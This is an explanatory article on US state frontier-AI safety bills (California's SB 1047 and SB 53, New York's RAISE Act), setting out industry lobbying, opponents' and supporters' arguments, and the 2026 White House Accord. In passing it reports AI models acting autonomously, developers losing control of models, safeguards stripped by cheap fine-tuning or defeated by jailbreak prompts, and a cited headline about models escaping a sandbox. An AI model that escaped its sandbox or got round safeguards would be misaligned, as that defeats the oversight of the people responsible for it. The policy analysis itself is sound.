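# Industry opposition to AI safety legislation in the United States: competitiveness arguments, lobbying campaigns and claims about startup liability

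## The bills and who took sides

Since 2024, legislators in several American states have proposed safety duties for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Much of the technology industry has opposed these bills, including venture capital firms, startup founders, large AI developers and trade associations. Their supporters have been the legislators who wrote the bills, a few AI safety groups and, on some bills, one of the large developers. The main disputes have been over three bills. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

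The bills deal with rare but very large harms from frontier models, which are AI models among the most capable of their time. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack, or act on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. None of the bills imposes obligations on a company for using AI to screen job applicants or write advertisements.

"Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy. The usual legal threshold is 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a computing cluster as linked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. The smallest such cluster, running continuously at its theoretical maximum speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold.

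Each bill's central requirement is a safety protocol, a document in which the developer states how it tests for and limits severe risks. SB 1047 called this a "safety and security protocol"; SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act call it a "frontier AI framework". The developer writes the document, publishes it with trade secrets and other sensitive information redacted, and then has to follow it, so much of what the state enforces is the company's own commitments.

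Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, or state law displaces local law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides for both. It overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' handling of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Opponents of the state bills have also pressed Congress for a preemption statute.

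### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that reached its first hearing that April already included duties for both developers and the firms that supply computing power, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The Assembly passed the final text 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day.

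That text applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further to change or specialise its behaviour) also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year from 2027, with the dollar thresholds adjusted only for inflation.

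Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and adopt a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, is the care a sensible person in the same position would take.

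Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be serious crimes if a human did them. Other harms of similar gravity also qualified. A developer could not release a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

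From 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, which in an earlier draft carried the penalty of perjury. Employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection from retaliation. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model.

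The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047, and the largest civil penalties depended on the cost of the compute used to train the model. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. Those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, and $100 million and $300 million for a model trained with $1 billion of compute. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, with no fixed cap in the bill, and a court order to stop the conduct. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

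### SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Wiener had also written. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation and SB 1047 as a stricter version of it. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

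The compute threshold is still 10^26 operations, but the count now includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, and the $100 million training-cost test is gone. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

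A large frontier developer must publish a safety protocol, review it at least once a year, and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries (every three months by default) of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. "Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

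Smaller frontier developers have fewer obligations. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Like large developers, they must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must not retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns.

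SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models, and it has no shutdown or audit requirement. The bill versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an audit requirement, due to begin in 2030, was removed before passage. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers that fail to publish or report what the law requires, make a prohibited false statement, or break their own safety protocol.

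### The RAISE Act

New York's bill has two texts, and people often confuse them when describing it. Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat with a degree in computer science, sponsored the bill in the Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. The Senate passed it on 12 June 2025, according to *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025).

The June text closely resembled SB 1047. It applied to any "large developer", which the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B* defined as a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), these developers had to adopt a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model whose deployment would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could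 seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, a week after Trump's executive order. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she noted that she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

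The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the June text of the RAISE Act and replaced it with one largely in SB 53's words. It adopted SB 53's revenue test of $500 million and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. It also removed the ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk and moved the start date from 90 days after signing to 1 January 2027.

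New York's law still requires more than California's in several ways. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement at least every two years, and a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, administers the law and can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act does not give private citizens a right to sue.

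New York has spent the autumn of 2026 preparing for the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The state's new AI oversight office had made its first full-time hire by September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The portal led some outlets to write as though the law were already in force, including Chip Dispatch in *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A third state, Illinois, has its own law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027.

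The RAISE Act has two columns in the table because the industry campaigned mostly against the June text, but companies will have to comply with the amended one.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, June 2025 text | RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Signed 19 December 2025, then replaced | In force from 1 January 2027 |
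| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost; some fine-tuners; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of frontier models with over $100 million in total training compute costs | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety protocol, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Safety protocol, safeguards, no deployment at unreasonable risk | As SB 53, plus a disclosure filing and a share of the office's costs |
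| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; Financial Services office for filings |
| Largest civil penalty on a developer | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost, with damages on top | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The parties

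In Sacramento the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that helps to draft it and lobbies for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit in San Francisco; Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group that later shortened its name to Encode. For SB 53 the official analysis, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists Economic Security California Action and Encode again, with the Secure AI Project in place of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Encode also campaigned for the RAISE Act. (In New York "sponsor" means the legislator, so Bores and Gounardes are that bill's sponsors.)

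Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, has been the most persistent opponent. It fought SB 1047, criticised SB 53 and opposed the RAISE Act. Y Combinator, which gives new companies money and training in exchange for shares, concentrated on SB 1047. In June 2024 it organised a letter from more than a hundred startup founders opposing the bill.

Three large developers, Meta, Google and OpenAI, each sent California legislators a letter objecting to SB 1047. Meta, whose main models were open-weight at the time (anyone could download, run and alter them), also lobbied against SB 53. The AI Alliance, an industry and university group that Meta founded with IBM, opposed the RAISE Act. Google was less visible on the two later bills, though trade associations it belongs to opposed both.

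OpenAI softened its position in 2025. In August it wrote to Newsom asking that California treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards, and it did not endorse SB 53. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, OpenAI expressed support for it while calling for a federal law.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the exception among the big companies, although its support came gradually. In July 2024 it declined to back SB 1047 without amendments, many of which Wiener accepted. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, which was less than a full endorsement. The company endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It took no formal position on the RAISE Act when the legislature passed it, and one of its founders, Jack Clark, voiced reservations about the June text. By the time the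 act was signed in December, both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

The trade associations were more consistent, with TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce opposing both California bills. The tech industry also opposed the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that industry lobbying came before Hochul's request for changes.

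Party and industry affiliation only roughly predict these positions. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed SB 1047, a bill by a Democrat from her own city. Elon Musk, who owned a company training frontier models, urged California to pass it.

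## The case against the bills, as opponents make it

Different groups opposed SB 1047 for different reasons. Investors and startups objected mainly to legal uncertainty and its cost for small firms. Large developers thought the federal government should handle the most serious risks, and academic researchers feared losing the open-weight models they work with. Most of the detailed arguments date from the summer of 2024. Legislators rewrote parts of the bill that June and again in August, so some objections applied to earlier versions but not to the one that passed.

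### Investors and startups

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made its fullest case in a fourteen-page letter to Wiener on 2 August, when its funds held investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI. The firm first objected to the bill's wording, which at that date required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The only guidance on the phrase was that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". There were also no standard benchmarks for AI safety, so the firm expected developers and auditors to struggle to tell what counted as compliance.

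The firm argued that this uncertainty would fall hardest on small companies. Large software companies already employ lawyers who can handle certifications and audits, while a startup has to pay outside counsel with money it would otherwise spend on computing power. Those lawyers would tell the startup to list every conceivable risk, which would make its filings less informative. The firm cited accounting research in which financial analysts made worse decisions once companies' disclosures passed a certain volume. In June, Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, had already called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation" and a case of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they govern (Midha 2024, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*).

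The cost argument is plausible for any company that has to comply. The capture argument is weaker, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to the bill. Their opposition does not disprove it, since a big company can dislike a rule even if it hurts smaller rivals more, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents wanted the bill for their own protection.

Andreessen Horowitz and Midha also expected the thresholds to catch startups before long. The firm pointed out that some startups had raised well over $100 million and that the compute used in training was growing about fourfold a year. It cited the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would cover a modern phone. Midha argued that better algorithms would soon let models trained with far less compute match a model at the threshold, and that the bill would therefore cover more and more of them.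 But a model that needs less compute is more likely to fall below a compute threshold. Cheaper computing would push more models past 10^26 operations, but the bill would still apply only if their developers had spent $100 million.

The firm's objection about fine-tuning was better supported. The early August text applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. Later amendments added the $10 million minimum, and the bill's sponsors stressed in SafeSecureAI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change it.

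The founders' letter organised by Y Combinator focused on blame for misuse. "Developers often cannot predict all possible applications of their models", the signatories wrote, and they argued that liability for unintended misuse would discourage investment (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). They also warned that developers could go to jail. The National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade group, objected to the penalties too and complained that the bill regulated AI technology broadly (NVCA, 2024).

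### Large developers and trade groups

OpenAI's (2024) letter to Wiener on 21 August was mostly about who should regulate AI. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks have national security implications, and that the people who understand them work for federal bodies such as the National Security Council, the defence and intelligence agencies, and the new US AI Safety Institute. If states competed for the same few specialists, he argued, the expertise would be spread thinner and every government would do the job worse. He added that one federal framework would spare companies a patchwork of state laws and help the country compete with China. He would leave states to deal with hiring bias, deepfakes, and infrastructure such as data centres and power plants.

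Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That was largely fair, since Kwon disputed California's right to set and enforce the duties but did not call any of them unworkable. His argument therefore depends a good deal on whether the federal government would act. Kwon could point to bills in Congress, voluntary commitments by the companies and President Biden's executive order on AI. But the Republican Party's platform had already promised to repeal the order, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

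Meta's objections were more practical. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote in June 2024 that no benchmarks existed for the tests the bill called for. He also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had a direct stake, since people had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times. Google warned that California would become "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported.

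The trade groups found at least one real flaw. An earlier version of the bill exempted developers who could show that their model had no hazardous capabilities, but they had to determine this before training. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that the rule was confusing, but it deleted the exemption rather than revising it, so every covered model became subject to the full set of duties.

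Some federal politicians supported the companies. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected already visible harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. CalChamber (2024) publicised the letter, and OpenAI cited it.

### Researchers and open-source groups

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and the best known of the academics who opposed the bill, worried that legal risk would lead companies to stop releasing their models. Universities cannot afford to train frontier models, so their students and researchers study the ones that companies release, and academic work would suffer without them (Li, 2024, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*). The academics seldom claimed that the bill would regulate their own models,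 and Li acknowledged that university models fell below the threshold. She added that universities might cross it if the government funded them as generously as she thought it should.

Many startups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained. The argument that the bills would hurt startups indirectly, by reducing the supply of these models, is therefore stronger than the argument that they would hurt startups directly, because it does not require a startup to come anywhere near the bills' thresholds.

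Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, led a letter asking Newsom for a veto. The list of signatories in *Open Letter* (Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) has 228 entries, including two partners at Andreessen Horowitz and a director of the Chamber of Progress, so the three camps overlapped. In a comment beneath the letter, Joseph Gonzalez, another Berkeley professor, wrote that AI safety research itself needs open models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, also commented, predicting that developers unsure what a court would call reasonable would copy one another's precautions and that safety practice would stop improving.

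Andrew Ng, who founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, also worried about courts. Ng's *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024) describes a team that releases a model with safeguards it sincerely thinks are reasonable. Some years later, after opinion has changed, a prosecutor persuades a jury that they were not. Open-source contributors often have no revenue to pay lawyers or auditors, so Ng expected many to stop releasing advanced work. The bill's final standard of reasonable care partly answers this worry, since courts have centuries of precedent for it, but precedent about other products is of limited help with a technology whose risks experts still dispute.

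Some open-source organisations criticised the bill more mildly. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported its aims but asked for a clearer standard of assurance, a broader definition of open source, and duties proportionate to each party's ability to cause or prevent harm. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that making developers more accountable was in line with the company's views. Jernite complained, however, that the drafters had overlooked models built by public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers.

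### Regulating uses or regulating models

Many of these objections rest on the argument that law should regulate how people use AI, not the models themselves. The argument's first premise is that a model is a general-purpose tool. Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad* (2024) compares it to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.

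The second premise is that harm depends on the application and the person using it. Ng, following the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, thinks nobody can tell whether an AI model is safe by examining the model, just as nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

The third premise is that the maker cannot foresee or control every use. Mozilla and its co-signatories gave the example of a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that no one will type a ransom note with it. If people should answer only for what they can foresee and prevent, the law should hold the user responsible. Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already punishes anyone who builds a biological weapon or commits a major cyberattack. Midha made the broadest claim, that "there should be zero liability at the model layer."

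The argument works well for ordinary harms but less well for the harms these bills address. A lender that uses a model to discriminate, or a fraudster who clones a voice, is easy to distinguish from the company that trained the model, and a regulator who knows the setting can judge the risk better.

California's SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to avoid a short list of disasters, not to foresee every use. A ransom note would not come close to counting as a critical harm. The final text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own conduct had not caused or materially enabled.

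The main reply to this argument is that only the developer can limit some dangerous capabilities. The developer decides how to train the model, including which requests to train it to refuse, and can test it before anyone else has access. It is also the only party that can protect the original weights from theft. A hospital or bank building on the model can do none of this. Criminal prosecution happens after the crime, which is too late when the crime is a mass killing, and there may be no malicious user to prosecute if a model does serious damage while acting largely on its own. Mozilla and the others proposed assigning responsibility according to ability to prevent harm, which in these cases would put much of the duty on the developer.

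Ng argues that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of their models. Users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards of closed models, and Ng conceded that there was no known defence against someone fine-tuning an open model to remove its safeguards. Opponents conclude that it is unfair to hold the developer responsible. But if nobody can control a model after its release, the decision to release it matters more, and only the developer makes that decision. Much of the disagreement depends on how dangerous people expect the next models to be. Someone who thinks catastrophic misuse is mostly science fiction, as Midha did, will see the bills as a heavy burden with almost no benefit.

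### The shutdown clause

SB 1047 was hardest to apply to open-weight models, and the dispute centred on the clause requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, thousands of people may be running copies on their own machines, and it cannot stop them. The shutdown requirement would therefore in effect forbid open-weight release.

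Legislators tried several wordings. One version, from early June 2024, exempted models used under a licence not granted "on a discretionary basis", according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The drafters apparently meant the standing licences on open models, which anyone can accept. The California Chamber of Commerce complained, with some justification, that the exemption was hard to interpret.

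The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced it later that month. The committee's definition of a full shutdown covered the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all of its derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee explained that it meant to leave out derivatives beyond developers' control, and that developers could build the shutdown capability into their hardware. It assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch.

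The words about control, however, appeared only in the third item. Suppose Meta had released a covered model and a university had downloaded it. The bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the third item would not have required Meta to be able to shut down the university's copy. But the copy was also a covered model in the ordinary sense, and the second item made no exception for models outside the developer's control. In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz relied on the second item to conclude that the duty applied to every covered model, whoever controlled it. Four days later, Li wrote that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, wrote in *Dear Fei-Fei* that he understood the clause not to apply once a model had left its developer's control.

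Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) strongly criticizes several of the opponents' claims but treats this one as a closer call, which seems right because the committee's intention was clear but its drafting wasn't. In the final amendments, legislators changed the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer", which removed the basis for the literal objection. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, still thought compliance would be a significant burden for open-source developers. One reason he gave in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* was that they cannot track later changes or make sure an off switch works. The final text did not require a working switch for copies outside the developer's control, but the difficulty of tracking changes affected other duties.

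The most important of these was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban also covered the model's derivatives, and the safety protocol had to consider what others might do by modifying the model. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Training an open model to refuse harmful requests would therefore have done little to satisfy the ban, and the developer would have needed some reason to think the model was not very dangerous without those refusals.

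The Assembly committee also doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across the whole range of fine-tuning for which the bill held it responsible, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute used to train a model at the bill's threshold. But OpenAI had found that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many.

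R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* states the open-weight objection more accurately than the talk of kill switches does. It accepts that the bill banned no existing open model but predicts "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today’s frontier". Whether that would have happened depends on the capabilities of later models. If a model could give real help with a biological weapon, reasonable care might well have meant keeping its weights private, and supporters would say that the law was then working as intended. Less dangerous models could still have been released under the rule, although a cautious company might have kept their weights private anyway.

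### What opponents would accept

The groups' terms reflect their market positions. OpenAI sold access to closed models that it could turn off, and it did not complain about the shutdown clause in its 2024 letter. By August 2025 it had said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. In the letter asking Newsom to accept European or federal standards, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, described the code's requirements as similar to many that California was considering. Lehane also wanted smaller developers exempted from requirements that larger ones could more easily bear. OpenAI had thus accepted many of the safety duties but wanted them to come from one authority, without duplication. Its support for the RAISE Act that December fits this position.

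Several academic critics also shifted their positions. After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, which Li helped lead, and a 2025 California State Senate press release on SB 53 presents the group's report as background to the bill. Other opponents of SB 1047 signed a letter supporting State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on voluntary AI testing, according to the California State Senate's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*. In 2024, Ng wanted a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, standards for watermarking AI content and more money for safety research. Those measures are compatible with regulating uses of AI, though the first two would do little about the disasters SB 1047 targeted.

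The investors' proposals were the furthest from the bills. In 2024 Midha wanted laws against misuse, spending on defences against AI-assisted attacks, and faster open-source development, with no liability for model developers. Even the federal regime that OpenAI wanted would conflict with this position if it made developers liable. Andreessen Horowitz later criticised SB 53, which had no shutdown clause, audit requirement or ban on release, so clearer drafting of SB 1047 would probably not have ended the firm's opposition. Meta also lobbied against SB 53, so its opposition by then could not have been about a shutdown clause.

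## The case for the bills, as supporters make it

Supporters argue that frontier models could do severe harm, and that the companies building them profit from moving quickly while other people bear much of the risk. They expect competition to weaken any voluntary safety promise. They also think the bills are modest, because the large developers had already promised to do most of what SB 53 requires.

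### Who carries the risk

Supporters rely mostly on expert judgement for the claim that severe harm is possible, because none of the disasters the bills describe has happened. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, supported SB 1047. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes a joint letter in which three leading AI experts and a founding figure of internet law wrote that the risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades". The bill's backers told Lovely that they worried more about mass-casualty events than about human extinction, so their case does not depend on the most extreme forecasts.

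In June 2025, the working group that Newsom set up after his veto reported more evidence than in its March draft that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that developers could lose control of their models. The group relied partly on test results from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

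Supporters also argue that developers have too little incentive to test for safety. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival, and it bears that loss itself. If it skips the tests and the model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the damage falls on people who never dealt with the company. Lovely recounts that Jack Clark of Anthropic said in 2023 that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours". Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of SB 1047's sponsors, said the people now setting safety standards for everyone else could fit in a minivan.

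Lawsuits can make a developer pay for some of the harm, but only after it happens, and no company could pay the full damages from a mass killing.

### Promises without penalties

Wiener described SB 53 as turning developers' voluntary safety commitments into law. Seven leading companies gave the Biden White House a set of such commitments in July 2023, and eight more joined that September, according to a fact sheet reposted on Longterm Wiki.

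One complaint supporters have about promises of this kind is that nobody can check them. Dario Amodei wrote in his letter to Newsom on SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2024) that some companies had still not adopted a safety protocol and others had been vague about theirs. He added that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its protocol or its test results.

Supporters also complain that companies drop promises that become expensive. Anthropic (2025) warned in its endorsement of SB 53 that developers of increasingly powerful models might "dial back" their safety programmes to compete. Some evidence now supports this concern. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds, according to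 KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

SB 53 only partly solves the problem. A large developer must follow its published protocol but may also rewrite it, so a company under pressure can weaken its protocol and still comply. The company must explain the change, which helps by making it public but does not prevent it. Amodei pointed out this weakness in 2024, when he wrote that under transparency rules alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. He also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, but SB 53 creates no new liability for harm.

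The description of the bills as making companies' promises binding fits SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, but SB 1047 went well beyond what most companies had promised.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has also relied on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models, but the government kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it.

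On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The one-page text commits them to monitor what their models can do, to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, to bring in outside evaluators, and to have an independent board committee review progress. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" and that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

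The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

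In the accord, six companies have now promised to hire outside auditors, which SB 1047 would have required and SB 53 does not. That undermines the claim that audits are unworkable, but opponents of the bills can point out that the companies made the promise without a federal statute. No one will know how thorough the audits are until at least 2027. If a large developer wrote the audit into its SB 53 safety protocol and then skipped it, California could seek a penalty.

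### Who supports state laws, and why they did not wait

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed civil society groups, labour organisations, AI safety groups and Anthropic among SB 53's supporters in September 2025. Some startup founders also backed the bill, including Steve Newman, whose company Writely became Google Docs, and Andreas Stuhlmüller of the research-tool company Elicit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained that the law required less of AI companies than of sandwich shops.

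Support among AI company employees is harder to measure. In 2024 a researcher at a leading company told Lovely that safety colleagues seemed "broadly supportive" of SB 1047, but that is one person's impression. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The letter is good evidence of alarm inside the companies, but it called for a much larger step than anything in these bills.

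Many supporters would prefer a federal law. Wiener said so in 2024, but noted that Congress had not meaningfully regulated technology in decades, apart from the TikTok ban. California had meanwhile passed its own laws on data privacy and net neutrality. Goldman reported that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that SB 1047 would put into statute measures that a later president could otherwise rescind. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI six months later.

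Supporters' forecast about Congress has also been correct so far. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, California Democrats who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it, and Khanna still wanted a federal regulator.

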